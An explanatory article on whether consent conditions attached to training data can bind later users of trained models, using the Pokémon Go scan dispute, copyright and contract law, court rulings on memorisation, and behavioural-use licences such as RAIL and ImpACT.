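# Can data holders' consent restrict how trained models are later used?

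## From a data holder's consent to a deployed model

People and organisations that let others use their data often attach conditions. A hospital may release X-rays only for medical research, and a photographer may refuse military customers. Such a condition, called a use restriction, limits what others may do with the data or with a model trained on it. Machine learning makes use restrictions hard to enforce because training produces a new object, the model, which can pass through several companies and reach one that has never seen the data or its terms. Whether the original condition still has force at that company depends on the law and on who physically has the model.

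### The Pokémon Go scans

A June 2026 dispute over data from Pokémon Go shows how far data can travel. In the mobile game, released in 2016, players catch virtual creatures at real places. From about 2021, its developer, Niantic, gave in-game rewards to players who filmed landmarks with their phones and uploaded the clips. Niantic was open about one use of these clips. *Building a Large Geospatial Model to Achieve Spatial Intelligence* (Brachmann and Prisacariu, 2024) presents an AI model for understanding physical places. A note at the top explains that optional player scans helped build the model and that merely playing the game did not.

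In 2025 Niantic sold its games to the Saudi-owned company Scopely for $3.5 billion. The mapping technology and the scans went to a new company, Niantic Spatial. That December, Niantic Spatial announced a partnership with Vantor, a US firm that sells satellite imagery and navigation software to defence and intelligence customers. Vantor (2025) said the joint product will let drones, vehicles and people on the ground share one set of coordinates where GPS fails, for example because of jamming. Vantor's software locates a drone by matching its camera feed against 3D terrain data, and Niantic Spatial's does the same at ground level using its own model.

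The Dutch newspaper Trouw then connected the partnership to the players. It reported nearly 30 billion scans, according to NL Times' *Scans by Dutch Pokémon Go players may have helped U.S. develop military* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported billions of images and hundreds of millions of scans, so Trouw's figure probably counts individual images.

The companies' answers need careful reading, because several of them sound alike and mean different things.

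- **Confirmed.** Both companies told Guardian Australia that the scans helped to train Niantic's foundation models, the general-purpose models on which it builds its products, as Taylor reported in *Pokémon Go data trained AI that could assist military drones* (2026). Niantic Spatial called the scans "one component" of that training in a statement to the games site Kotaku. Earlier, answering Trouw about a deal with a delivery-robot company, it had said that the scans went into an "early version" of the model.
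- **Denied.** Both companies deny that Vantor received the scans. Niantic Spatial adds that its models are neither a copy of the scans nor a means of getting at them, and that Pokémon Go no longer sends it data. Vantor told Trouw that it would not use the game's data.
- **Declined.** Vantor would not tell Trouw whether the model it plans to deploy had learned from the scans in the past. Niantic Spatial, asked about the defence partnership, had "no new information to share".

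Kotaku also attributes a stronger denial to Vantor, that no Pokémon Go data was used to create the model. Neither NL Times nor the drone news site DroneXL, which both summarise Trouw's reporting, attributes so strong a denial to Vantor, and the claim fits poorly with what the two companies told Guardian Australia.

The players' scans probably contributed to the joint system, but outsiders cannot tell how much. In the December announcement, Niantic Spatial's chief technology officer credited its Large Geospatial Model with giving the system a shared frame of reference, and the scans helped train at least an early version of that model. But Fortune reports that the model increasingly learns from business customers' data, and the companies' answers do not make clear whether the version meant for Vantor was developed from the early one. The Decoder's *Pokémon Go data helped train AI now linked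 to military drones* also found no public evidence that the scans will be part of Vantor's separate US Army contract for 3D terrain data, worth up to $217 million.

This broke no promise in the terms that players accepted. DroneXL reports that players who scanned agreed to extra terms that let Niantic transfer and sublicense its rights in the footage. WIPO (2017), the UN's intellectual property agency, quoted a similar clause from Niantic's earlier game, Ingress. Niantic (2025) published terms of service in May of that year, after most of the scans were made. They contain a perpetual licence that can pass through "multiple tiers" of sublicensees and covers the products and technologies of whoever ends up with the footage. The clause does not exclude any kind of customer or use.

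Niantic had told players that the filming was meant to create new augmented-reality experiences for users. Its privacy policy stated this goal, according to the unofficial copy in Diffchecker's *Niantic Privacy Policy changes 21/06/2021* (2021), and a Niantic help page gave much the same reason. In contract, though, stating one goal does not rule out others. (Data protection law is stricter about stated purposes, under a rule called purpose limitation, to the extent that the scans count as personal data.) The case therefore shows a missing restriction. The Swarm's petition, *Don't Let Pokémon Go Data Guide Military Drone Attacks*, now asks Scopely and Niantic Spatial to promise that neither the scans nor "models trained on that data" will ever serve military or surveillance technology. Such a promise would be a use restriction that covers models, but the petition came years after the training.

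### The chain from data subject to deployer

Several parties can stand between a person in a dataset and a machine that acts on a model's output. The data subject is the person whom personal data is about. The data holder is whoever can grant or refuse access to the data, and is often someone else. For example, patients are the data subjects of a hospital's records, but the hospital decides which researchers may see those records. In Pokémon Go, a passer-by who walks into the frame of a player's clip is a data subject, although Niantic promised to obscure faces. Nobody asks for the passer-by's consent. The player who chooses whether to upload the clip is a data holder, and Niantic becomes one too when it receives the clip.

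Next, a dataset publisher gathers material from many holders and releases it as a collection. A model developer trains a model on the collection. A distributor passes the model on, perhaps by offering it for download or building it into a larger product. The deployer uses it for a real task. One company can fill several of these roles, as Niantic did when it collected the scans and trained on them. If Vantor sells the joint product, it will be a distributor, and the armed force or company that flies the drone will be the deployer.

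That deployer would be four handovers away from the player: from the player to Niantic, then to Niantic Spatial, then to Vantor, and finally to Vantor's customer. The companies say the scans go no further than Niantic Spatial, and that the last two handovers transfer a model or access to one.

### What training does to data

A model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that does arithmetic with them. Large models have billions of weights, which typically start out random. The training program takes an example, has the model compute an answer, measures how wrong the answer is, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made it less wrong. Write *w* for the weights, *x* for the example, *L* for the error and *η* for a small step size. One step of training is then

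*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* · ∇*L*(*w*(old), *x*)

where ∇*L* lists, for each weight, how fast the error would grow if that weight rose. The program repeats the step a great many times on different examples. Afterwards the developer can delete the examples and the model will work just as well, since all it needs is the accumulated result of those small shifts.

A model can thus depend on data without containing a copy that anyone could find. Fitting a straight line to a thousand points is a simple example. Two numbers describe the line, its slope and its height, and both depend on all thousand points, so moving any one point will usually tilt or shift the line a little. Yet nobody can recover a single point from the line alone, and a different thousand points could have produced the same line. The line depends on a point in the sense that it would probably have come out differently without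 it, which is a fact about how the line was produced and can't be found by examining the line itself.

Niantic Spatial's models may depend heavily on the scans even if, as the company says, they are not copies of them. Jeroen van den Hoven, an ethicist at TU Delft, told Trouw that development would never have gone so fast without the players, but that it is hard to identify which parts of the model came from their scans, NL Times reports.

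Unlike a line, a model with billions of weights has room to memorise, and it can sometimes reproduce an item from its training data almost exactly, especially one that occurred there many times. But a model can also learn from an item it could never reproduce, so a failed attempt to extract the item does not show that the developer left it out. Statistical tests for training data exist, but they also have limits. Developers often start a new model from an old one's weights, which carries over what the old model learned without anyone opening the original files again. Data used only in an "early version" may therefore still influence later ones.

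Some reports mention both a model and a 3D map made from the scans. Unlike a model, a map records the shape of particular places, so someone with access could compare its record of a statue with a scan of that statue. Niantic Spatial's statement to Kotaku covers scans and models but not maps.

Who can run a model depends on who has its weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. A hosted model stays on its operator's computers, and customers send it requests and get answers. In a middle case that matters a good deal for defence work, the developer gives the weights privately to one customer under a contract.

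### Three ways to bind a distant deployer

The strongest option would be a right enforceable against everyone. A landowner can eject a trespasser who never signed a contract, and a copyright owner can sue a copier she has never met. If data holders had such a right over models, they could enforce it however long the chain of parties between them and the model's user. But such rights attach to something definite, such as a particular film or information about a particular person. It is debatable whether they extend to weights that depend on the film without containing it.

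An unbroken chain of agreements can work without any such right. Each party promises the previous one to respect the restriction and, through a flow-down clause, to require the same promise from the next. Niantic Spatial's *Business and Developer Terms* include such a clause to protect the company. A customer may let third parties use its application only under a written agreement consistent with those terms. Niantic Spatial chose the conditions that are passed down the chain, and the policy attached to its terms bars hate speech and content from violent extremists, among other things, but does not mention military use. Any separate written agreement also overrides the standard terms, and Vantor may well have one. If one recipient leaves out the clause, or someone obtains the model without agreeing to anything, recipients further along the chain have not promised to respect the restriction.

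Whoever keeps physical control of a model, or of a part it cannot work without, can restrict its use without any promise from the deployer. The operator of a hosted model can see who is using it and cut them off. Niantic Spatial reserves this power in the same business terms, which let it monitor a customer's use and suspend access without notice if it reasonably believes the customer has broken the terms. Publishing the weights permanently ends that control. Military use weakens it even if the weights are never published, because whoever jams GPS may also jam the drone's data link, and a drone that cannot reach a server has to carry what it needs on board. Niantic Spatial's *Spatial solutions for mission-critical operations* advertises systems that need minimal connectivity and can run at the "tactical" edge, meaning on equipment in the field. The power to cut off access belongs to Niantic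 Spatial, so the players would need an enforceable promise from the company to use it on their behalf.

### Four questions for any mechanism

Suppose the scanning terms had from the start prohibited military use of the scans and of any model trained on them. Whether that prohibition would have had any effect depends on four questions, which also apply to every other legal or technical mechanism.

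1. **Does the restriction bind the deployer?** The sentence would have bound Niantic, which made the agreement with the players. It would have reached Vantor and Vantor's customers only if each company along the way had passed it on, or if the players had some right that holds against strangers.

2. **Can anyone notice a breach?** The players learned of the partnership because the two companies issued a press release. When a newspaper asked whether the scans had shaped the model in question, Vantor declined to say, and a player has no way to look inside. A quieter deal might never have come to light.

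3. **Who may act on it?** A right to complain is worth little to people who cannot afford to use it. Under the 2025 terms from Niantic, players in the United States who did not opt out within 30 days could bring claims only one by one, mostly in private arbitration, with no class actions. (The clause did not apply in the European Economic Area or the United Kingdom.) One player's loss from one clip of a fountain is tiny. A passer-by in the clip would have had no contract to sue on.

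4. **Does the remedy stop the use?** An award of money leaves the drone flying. So does an order to delete the scans, because the weights stay as they are. To end the use, a remedy has to reach the model: the operator cuts off the service, the deployer stops running its copy, or the developer replaces the model with one that never learned from the scans and the deployer actually switches over.

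## Whether copyright and contract carry a restriction into the model

Contract and copyright are the usual legal tools for attaching conditions to data. A contract binds only those who agreed to it, but copyright is a property right, so it also applies to strangers who copy the work. A licence usually combines the two, permitting something that copyright would otherwise forbid and adding contractual promises.

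*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) explains that US courts distinguish between "conditions" and "covenants" in a licence, and that the distinction can decide a case. A condition limits the permission, so someone who breaks it copies without permission and infringes copyright. A covenant is only a promise, and breaking it leads only to a contract claim. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court treated terms in an open-source software licence as conditions. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), another appeals court added that breaking a term infringes copyright only if the term has some connection to the owner's rights under copyright, such as the right to make copies.

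### From a photograph to a drone

Suppose a photographer licenses aerial images to a developer "not for military use". The developer trains an image-recognition model on them, along with millions of other pictures. It then sells a copy of the model to a defence contractor, which installs it in a drone.

| Step | Photographer's contract claim | Photographer's copyright claim |
|---|---|---|
| The developer copies the images to train a model for an army | Yes, against the developer | Yes, if the ban is a condition and no legal exception allows the copying |
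| The developer copies the images to train a general model, with no military customer in view | None yet | None, because the licence permits this copying |
| The developer sells the model to the contractor | Against the developer, if the ban covers models | Only if the weights contain a copy of an image |
| The contractor runs the model in a drone | None against the contractor | Only if the weights contain a copy of an image |

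Her position is strongest if the developer intended the model for an army from the start, because the licence then doesn't cover the copying itself. If the developer found its military customer two years after training, it had copied the images for a purpose the licence allowed.

Her contract claim over the sale depends on the contract's wording. If it restricts only the images, the developer can argue that they never left its servers and that the contractor uses a list of numbers, not photographs. A ban on military use of "the images and any model trained on them" removes that argument. The developer can promise this about its own product even if no one holds copyright in the weights.

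The photographer's ban is harder to enforce against the contractor. Many legal systems hold an outsider liable for knowingly inducing someone to break a contract, so the contractor would run some risk if it had read her licence before buying, but not if it had bought without knowing the licence's terms. In that second case, the ban would bind the contractor only if the weights contain a copy of her work or the developer included the ban in its own terms.

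### Henderson and Lemley's case against terms on models

Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubt that a developer's terms would hold up well in court. When they wrote, they knew of no developer that had sued to enforce a responsible-use term, even after clear misuse. Companies had suspended accounts, and Meta had sent takedown notices over unofficial copies of its Llama model but gave up as the copies spread.

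Henderson and Lemley start with whether anyone owns a copyright in a model's weights. US copyright requires a human author. In 2023 the US Copyright Office compared prompting an AI system to instructing a commissioned artist, because the person says what to depict and the machine determines how. Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to weights, since developers choose the data and the training method but the training process sets each number. US copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and a model's weights amount to a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. One objection is that copying object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, infringes copyright even though people can't readily read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is mostly a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights.

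A developer could fall back on copyright in its training set as a collection, or in the software that runs the model. Henderson and Lemley think neither would help much. Copyright in a collection requires creative selection, and most developers gather and filter their data automatically. A user can avoid the developer's software by loading the same weights with a different program. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) say that copyright probably doesn't cover the weights themselves, though courts have not settled the question.

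If nobody owns the weights, the developer's ban has to work as a contract, which depends on whether the user agreed to it. US courts generally enforce terms that a user accepted by clicking a button, but are much less willing to enforce terms that are only linked from a site. Terms are even harder to enforce for open-weight models, because people regularly re-upload them with the terms changed or missing. Many of these models never had such terms. Of the 500 most-downloaded models on the sharing site Hugging Face in January 2026, Chae and colleagues counted 106 with a use policy.

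Even a user who did agree may have a defence, because contract law in the United States is mostly state law, and federal copyright law displaces ("preempts") state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name. Most courts ask whether the claim requires an extra element that makes it different in kind from a complaint about copying. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), Genius, a site where fans transcribe song lyrics that it does not own, accused Google of copying the transcriptions in breach of the site's terms. The federal appeals court in New York rejected the contract claim because it was not different in kind from a copyright claim.

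*X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) went further. Bright Data had scraped public posts from the social network X and sold the data. Judge William Alsup, in a federal court in California, held that copyright law displaced X's claims because the claims conflicted with the law's purposes. They would have let X create a private copyright system over posts it did not own and deprive scrapers of fair use, the US defence for certain kinds of unlicensed copying.

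According to Henderson and Lemley, bans on competing with the developer are the most likely to fail on these grounds. They consider responsible-use terms more likely to survive. A ban on military use is probably one of these, since it restricts what someone does with a model rather than whether they copy it. Judges may also see a public interest in enforcing such terms. But if other courts adopt Alsup's reasoning, even responsible-use terms could fail.

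### Where contract claims succeed

Some cases that go the other way resemble the photographer's. *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) concerned a database of telephone listings, which US copyright barely protects. The terms that came with the product prohibited commercial use. A federal appeals court enforced them even though the buyer had never signed them, reasoning that "a simple two-party contract" is not equivalent to copyright. Many US courts still follow the decision, which upheld a restriction on how data could be used. Courts also enforce promises to pay for things that copyright does not protect. In *Montz v. Pilgrim Films* (2011), an appeals court allowed a contract claim seeking payment for an idea submitted for a television show.

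Alsup distinguished X's mass terms from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties. The rule that federal copyright law can displace contract terms is also specific to the US. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU database law does not stop a website operator from restricting by contract how others use its data, even when neither copyright nor the EU's special database right protects that data.

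Henderson and Lemley's argument is therefore strongest against standard terms on a model that anyone can download, and much weaker against a signed data licence. The photographer owns the copyright in her pictures, so her licence does not try to create ownership that the law denies her. A contractor that buys a model privately will normally sign an agreement too. Data holders without copyright, such as a company that sells sensor readings, are at greater risk in US courts because copyright law may preempt their contract claims, as it did Genius's.

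A contractual restriction does not bind a company that never agreed to it. US courts have occasionally enforced restrictions on a particular object or copy of a program against later owners. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this would work for AI, because there is probably no physical or intellectual property for the restriction to attach to.

### Whether a model is a copy of its training data

If the weights contain a copy of the photographs, the photographer does not need the contractor's agreement. In November 2025, two European courts ruled on whether a model's weights can contain copies of the works it was trained on.

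The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on Getty's photographs. By the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK and dropped its claims about the training itself, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. It continued with a claim for secondary infringement. Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects* explains that this part of UK law targets downstream dealings in infringing goods. It covers anyone who imports, possesses or deals in an article that they know, or have reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". A defence contractor that buys a model could be covered.

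Getty argued that the imported model was an infringing copy because Stability AI would have infringed Getty's copyright if it had made the weights in the UK. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith disagreed. Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case* quotes her conclusion that a model that "does not store or reproduce any copyright works", and never has, is not an infringing copy.

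A week later a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs largely word for word in response to simple requests. The court found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics. It held that this memorisation was itself an act of reproduction, separate from the copy that appears on a user's screen (Meese, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, 2025). Language models write by giving each possible next word or word fragment a probability. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes a passage that puts the probabilities for the memorised text at "often close to 100%".

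Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* describes the two rulings as a sharp contrast, but the facts also differed. Smith found that the model before her stored none of Getty's pictures, while the model in the Munich case reproduced lyrics nearly intact. Both rulings are compatible with the view that a model is a copy only of what it has memorised. Wyczik's *Lost in (incidental) memorization* disputes even this view, arguing that the Munich court stretched the meaning of "reproduction" by applying it to memorisation that is incidental to training.

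This view of copying is discouraging for the photographer. Famous lyrics appear on many websites, so a model trains on them many times, while one aerial image among millions probably leaves no recoverable copy. Copyright also protects how a picture expresses something, not the facts it shows. The developer of a drone's model wants it to learn what a runway or a truck looks like from above, and the photographer does not own that information.

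Both cases have gone to appeal. Smith gave Getty permission in December 2025, writing in the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* that the appeal had "a real prospect of success" on a novel and important point of law. Hogan Lovells lists that appeal as pending, and its *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the German one as pending before Munich's higher regional court. Getty's appeal matters more for use restrictions. If Getty's reading prevails, a model could be an infringing copy because of how its developer made it, even if it stores no pictures. A photographer whose licence the developer broke during training could then pursue a UK contractor that knew of the breach. Of the claims in these cases, this would come closest to a property right that follows data into a model.

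### Where training needs no permission

A licence condition can restrict a developer because the developer needs the licence. If the law already allows training without permission, the developer can ignore a photographer's licence offer, download the same images from her website and train a model for any customer. Breaking her condition would not infringe copyright, because the copying was lawful without a licence.

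In the United States, whether copyright restricts AI training depends on fair use, which courts judge case by case, based on factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. By July 2025, two lower courts had accepted the defence for AI training, according to Verfassungsblog (2025). Such rulings do not bind other courts, and a developer whose copying or product differs may not get the same result.

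The European Union instead has a written exception for "text and data mining", meaning automated analysis that extracts information such as patterns and trends. Article 4 of its 2019 copyright directive allows anyone to copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access to them. The Munich court applied the exception to the copying done to prepare a training set, but not to the training itself, because the lyrics remained in the finished model and were not used for further analysis there.

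Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General at the EU's Court of Justice, gave a more permissive reading on 3 November 2026 in *Like Company v Google*, the first case about generative AI to reach the court. Advocates General propose rulings to the judges, who are free to disagree. The case began with a Hungarian publisher's complaint about Google's Gemini chatbot. Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the questions about training because there was no evidence that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. He still gave his view that the mining exception generally allows training on protected works, according to a press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) warns that some of his views on such hypothetical matters are provisional. The judges are still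 deliberating, and if they leave the training questions unanswered, the disagreement with Munich will remain.

Copyright owners can opt out of the exception in Article 4 by expressly reserving their rights, in machine-readable form if the material is online. Commercial developers then need permission again. A photographer who wants to keep her work out of military models in the EU should therefore reserve her rights against all mining and write the ban into any licence she grants. She may not find anyone willing to sign, however. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that Szpunar's opinion presumes that publishers can bargain with AI companies, though no competition authority has found that they can. A lone photographer is presumably in a weaker position than a publisher.

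The copyright exceptions weaken a restriction less when the developer has actually agreed to it. The EU directive cancels contract terms that conflict with its mining exception for research organisations, but not terms that conflict with the general exception in Article 4. A commercial developer that has signed a ban on training models for military use therefore can't use Article 4 to escape it. US law is less clear. Judge Alsup counted the loss of fair use as a reason to reject X's terms, but his remark about negotiated contracts supports the same conclusion.

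Data that anyone can access without signing an agreement has the least protection. In *Meta Platforms v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal court in California rejected Meta's contract claim over scraping of Facebook and Instagram because Meta's terms did not cover the scraping of public pages that visitors can view while logged out. However, none of these exceptions requires a data holder to release data. A photographer who keeps her full-resolution originals off the web can still require a signed agreement before she releases them.

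### What a court can order, and who can ask

Contract damages are a poor remedy for breach of a military-use ban because they compensate for a loss, and a photographer who would have refused an army at any price has no lost fee to claim. Henderson and Lemley see the same difficulty for AI companies that try to enforce their own terms. The parties can agree on a sum in advance, but courts often refuse to enforce one that works as a punishment. US copyright law lets an owner claim statutory damages without proving a loss, but usually only if she registered the work before the infringement began.

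An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, suits her purpose better. In a contract case, a judge could forbid the developer to sell the model to any more military customers. That order would bind the developer but would not affect the copy already in the contractor's drone.

Copyright injunctions can reach further along the chain, but they cover only the infringing material. The Munich court largely granted GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). Hogan Lovells says the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI could presumably comply by offering a model without those nine lyrics for all the same purposes as before. Similarly, the photographer could get an order to remove her picture from the weights, but the contractor could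 still install the revised model in the same drone.

She could at least bring such a case in Germany against the contractor as well as the developer. Härting's *GEMA wins against OpenAI* warns that businesses that use an AI system can also face injunctions and damages claims. If the user is a government, other rules limit who can sue and what a court can order.

Only the copyright owner or someone who holds exclusive rights in the work can sue for infringement. Many data holders are neither. X had only a non-exclusive licence to its users' posts, and Genius did not own the lyrics on its site. A collecting society such as GEMA can bring a single case for many authors who each have too little at stake to justify the cost of suing alone.

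Normally, only the party who received a contractual promise can sue to enforce it. If the developer's contract with the contractor repeats the military ban, the contractor has made that promise to the developer, which may not want to sue a paying customer. English and US law sometimes let an outsider enforce a contract term if the parties meant it to benefit her, but commercial contracts often exclude this. The photographer's own licence would need to require every later contract to repeat the ban and name her as someone who can enforce it.

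## Licences that ban particular uses, and how their terms are lost

Some standard licences already require every later contract to repeat a ban on particular uses. The best known are the Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), which a volunteer group called the RAIL Initiative has promoted since 2019. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) justifies them on the grounds that ethical guidelines are hard to enforce and legislation is slow, while a developer can attach a licence to a model on the day of its release.

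RAIL licences are behavioural-use licences, which permit use of data, code or a model except for listed purposes. The RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* requires a RAIL licence to ban some uses and to contain a flow-down clause that covers modified versions as well as the original. Copyleft licences for open-source software similarly require modified versions of a program to keep the original's terms. The prefix "Open", as in OpenRAIL, means that the material is free of charge and that recipients may relicense it on any terms that keep the bans.

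### The clauses of an OpenRAIL licence

BigScience (2022), an open research collaboration that built the language model BLOOM, wrote the OpenRAIL-M licence for AI models in general. The licence lets anyone copy, modify, host and distribute the model worldwide, for free and in perpetuity. A developer may release a modified version under different terms, as long as those terms include its bans on particular uses.

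An attachment lists 13 banned uses, among them harassment, exploiting minors, impersonating people without their consent and giving medical advice. None mentions weapons, war or armed forces. The closest is a ban on producing information for the "administration of justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes", which might apply to a border agency but probably not to an air force. The list also bans unlawful uses, but many military uses of a model are lawful.

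The flow-down clause requires anyone who passes the model on to include the bans in their own agreement as an "enforceable provision" and to hand over a copy of the licence. "Distribution" includes offering the model as a hosted service, so a company cannot escape the clause by keeping the weights on its own servers. The duty also covers "derivatives", which include versions trained further on new data and new models trained on the original's outputs to imitate it. If the developer in the photographer's example had started from an OpenRAIL model, it would have had to include BigScience's bans in its agreement with the defence contractor, and the contractor would have had to do the same with its own customers.

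The licence is weak on termination because it calls its copyright grant "irrevocable" and has no general clause that ends the grant for misuse. (The patent grant does end if the user sues over patents.) A licensor who discovers a banned use would have to argue that the permission never covered it, which again raises the question of whether the restrictions are conditions or covenants. BigScience did reserve a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but this is little help against someone who runs downloaded weights offline. The same clause asked users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version of the model. A later variant, OpenRAIL++-M, dropped that request because users feared having to install every update, even a worse one, according to the RAIL Initiative.

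These licences give nothing to the people whose work trained the model. The definitions state that "The Data is not licensed under this License", and the model developer chooses which uses to ban.

### Licences on data, and whether they reach models

The RAIL Initiative labels its licences by what they restrict: D for data, A for applications, M for models and S for source code. Its naming guide says a RAIL-D licence has restrictions "only applied to the data", but also that RAIL restrictions follow derivative works. A RAIL-D licence could therefore reach a trained model if the licence's text counted the model as a derivative of the data.

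OpenRAIL-D seems to exist mostly in name. The RAIL Initiative offers sample licences for models, source code and applications, but none for data. Its online licence generator, which McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) describe in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, has the same three options. For older copyleft licences, the Open Source Initiative's *New licensing initiatives for AI training data* finds no legal certainty about how terms on training data apply to a model's outputs.

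AI2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, has ImpACT licences for both data and models, and their bans extend to derivatives. It defines a dataset's derivatives to include "a model trained on some or all of our data using any code" and any application that contains such a model. Anyone who distributes a derivative is supposed to put the bans into an enforceable agreement with the next user. On paper, a ban attached to the data would therefore still apply when the contractor used the model in a drone.

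Under the ImpACT licences, a violator has 30 days to fix the violation before AI2 can end the licence. If the violation was a banned use, AI2 may also name the violator publicly, which costs far less than a lawsuit. AI2 also sorted its releases by risk. Recipients of medium-risk data may not share the data but may distribute models trained on it, and recipients of high-risk data may distribute neither. A photographer might find the high-risk version most useful, because it allows no further recipients, who might otherwise receive the data or model without the licence terms.

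These licences do cover military use. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) compares seven licences and lists military weapons and "military surveillance" among the uses that ImpACT restricts. AI2 applied an ImpACT licence to Dolma, a large collection of text for training language models, but later moved Dolma to a licence that requires little more than attribution. According to McDuff and colleagues' 2025 paper, this switch enabled AI2 to release its OLMo models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which allows any use provided that people who pass the material on keep certain notices. The ImpACT licence's terms extended to trained models, which would have protected a data holder but was apparently what had prevented the permissive release.

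Te Hiku Media, a charitable broadcaster that tribes in the far north of New Zealand set up to revive the Māori language, has kept tighter control. It releases the speech and language tools it builds under Kaitiakitanga licences, named after a Māori word close in meaning to guardianship. The licence for its Papa Reo language service is meant to protect "the data, the models derived from the data" and the tools built from both. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, reports that the licence prohibits "surveillance, tracking, building Māori corpora, mining Māori data" and anything else inconsistent with Māori data sovereignty, the principle that Māori should govern data about themselves. Anyone who wants access must first sign a binding agreement.

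The form of access matters as well as the signed licence. Because Te Hiku looks after the data, builds the models and hosts the service itself, the terms don't have to pass through a chain of companies where they could be lost. But the licence cannot bind someone who collects Māori speech elsewhere, and Kukutai notes that New Zealand's privacy law does not recognise collective rights.

Some communities have no enforceable rights, so they use weaker tools than licences. The Passamaquoddy, a tribe in northeastern North America, have attached Traditional Knowledge labels to wax-cylinder recordings from 1890 held by the Library of Congress. The labels describe how the community wants people to treat the recordings, but they have no legal force.

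### Adoption and enforcement

Behavioural-use licences have been adopted mainly for models. On Hugging Face, McDuff and colleagues counted 209 repositories under RAIL licences in September 2022 and 4,035 in January 2023. By January 2024 there were 41,700, or 24.0% of the 174,163 model repositories that had a licence. High-profile releases such as the image generator Stable Diffusion drove much of the growth, because developers who modified those models generally had to keep the bans. RAIL ranked fourth by downloads, behind the Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licences.

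In 2025 McDuff and colleagues looked at 1.7 million models, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. Of the licensed models, 12.1% (roughly 79,000) had behavioural-use licences and 61.5% had open-source licences. The number with behavioural-use licences had nearly doubled since a count a little over a year earlier, though their share had halved. The real growth may have been smaller, because the earlier count listed Llama 2 licences separately, while the later one treated any licence with behavioural-use clauses as RAIL.

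In a January 2026 count of the 500 most-downloaded models, Chae and colleagues found that 17.8% had a custom licence with a built-in use policy. Another 3.4%, all from Google's Gemma family, had a separate policy, and 61.4% had permissive licences. Because the count covers only the most-downloaded models, it is not directly comparable with the earlier counts.

Datasets with such terms are much rarer. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) found 8,323 datasets under machine-learning licences, a category that includes behavioural-use licences. These were 9.2% of the datasets that had a licence, and most datasets had no licence.

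A behavioural-use licence does not necessarily ban military use. The licences for Meta's Llama 2 and the robotics platform GRID do, but the OpenRAIL licences in McDuff and colleagues' 2024 comparison do not. The RAIL generator now puts a ban on use "for weaponry or warfare" into every licence it produces. Developers had created 308 licences with it by May 2025, some of them for projects in autonomous driving or earth observation. They added the optional ban on military surveillance to only 16% of the 308 licences.

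According to McDuff and colleagues, nobody had tested these bans in court as of 2025. The RAIL Initiative treats a lawsuit as a last resort. It advises licensors to contact the user first, then to ask the hosting site to take the offending model down. A takedown might work against someone who republishes a model without its terms, but it doesn't affect a copy that a contractor has already installed.

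Licensors also struggle to find violations. Software that scans code can detect which model a program loads, but it reveals little about the program's purpose, and McDuff and colleagues call tools for tracking adherence "severely lacking". In 2020, Contractor and colleagues suggested that licensors require audits or periodic reports of use. A large company could probably insist on these in a negotiated deal, but a researcher who posts a model publicly has no practical way to collect reports from thousands of strangers.

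### Where the terms disappear

Several research groups have measured how often licence terms survive when data and models are passed on. Jewitt and colleagues call the loss of these terms "licence drift".

Licence terms can be lost before any training begins. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research project led by Shayne Longpre, audited the licence labels on datasets. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the audit found many datasets with no explicit licence documentation, and that some hosting platforms labelled datasets more permissively than their creators had intended. A developer who checked such a label could train on restricted data without knowing it.

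Licence terms also change when developers build new models from old ones. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They compared 320,065 pairs of parent and derived models and found that the licence differed in 14.98% of them. They then arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the changes. That order runs broadly from restrictive to permissive, and 84% of changes followed it. When developers changed the Gemma licence, which has use restrictions and a flow-down duty, they most often replaced it with Apache or MIT terms, which have neither.

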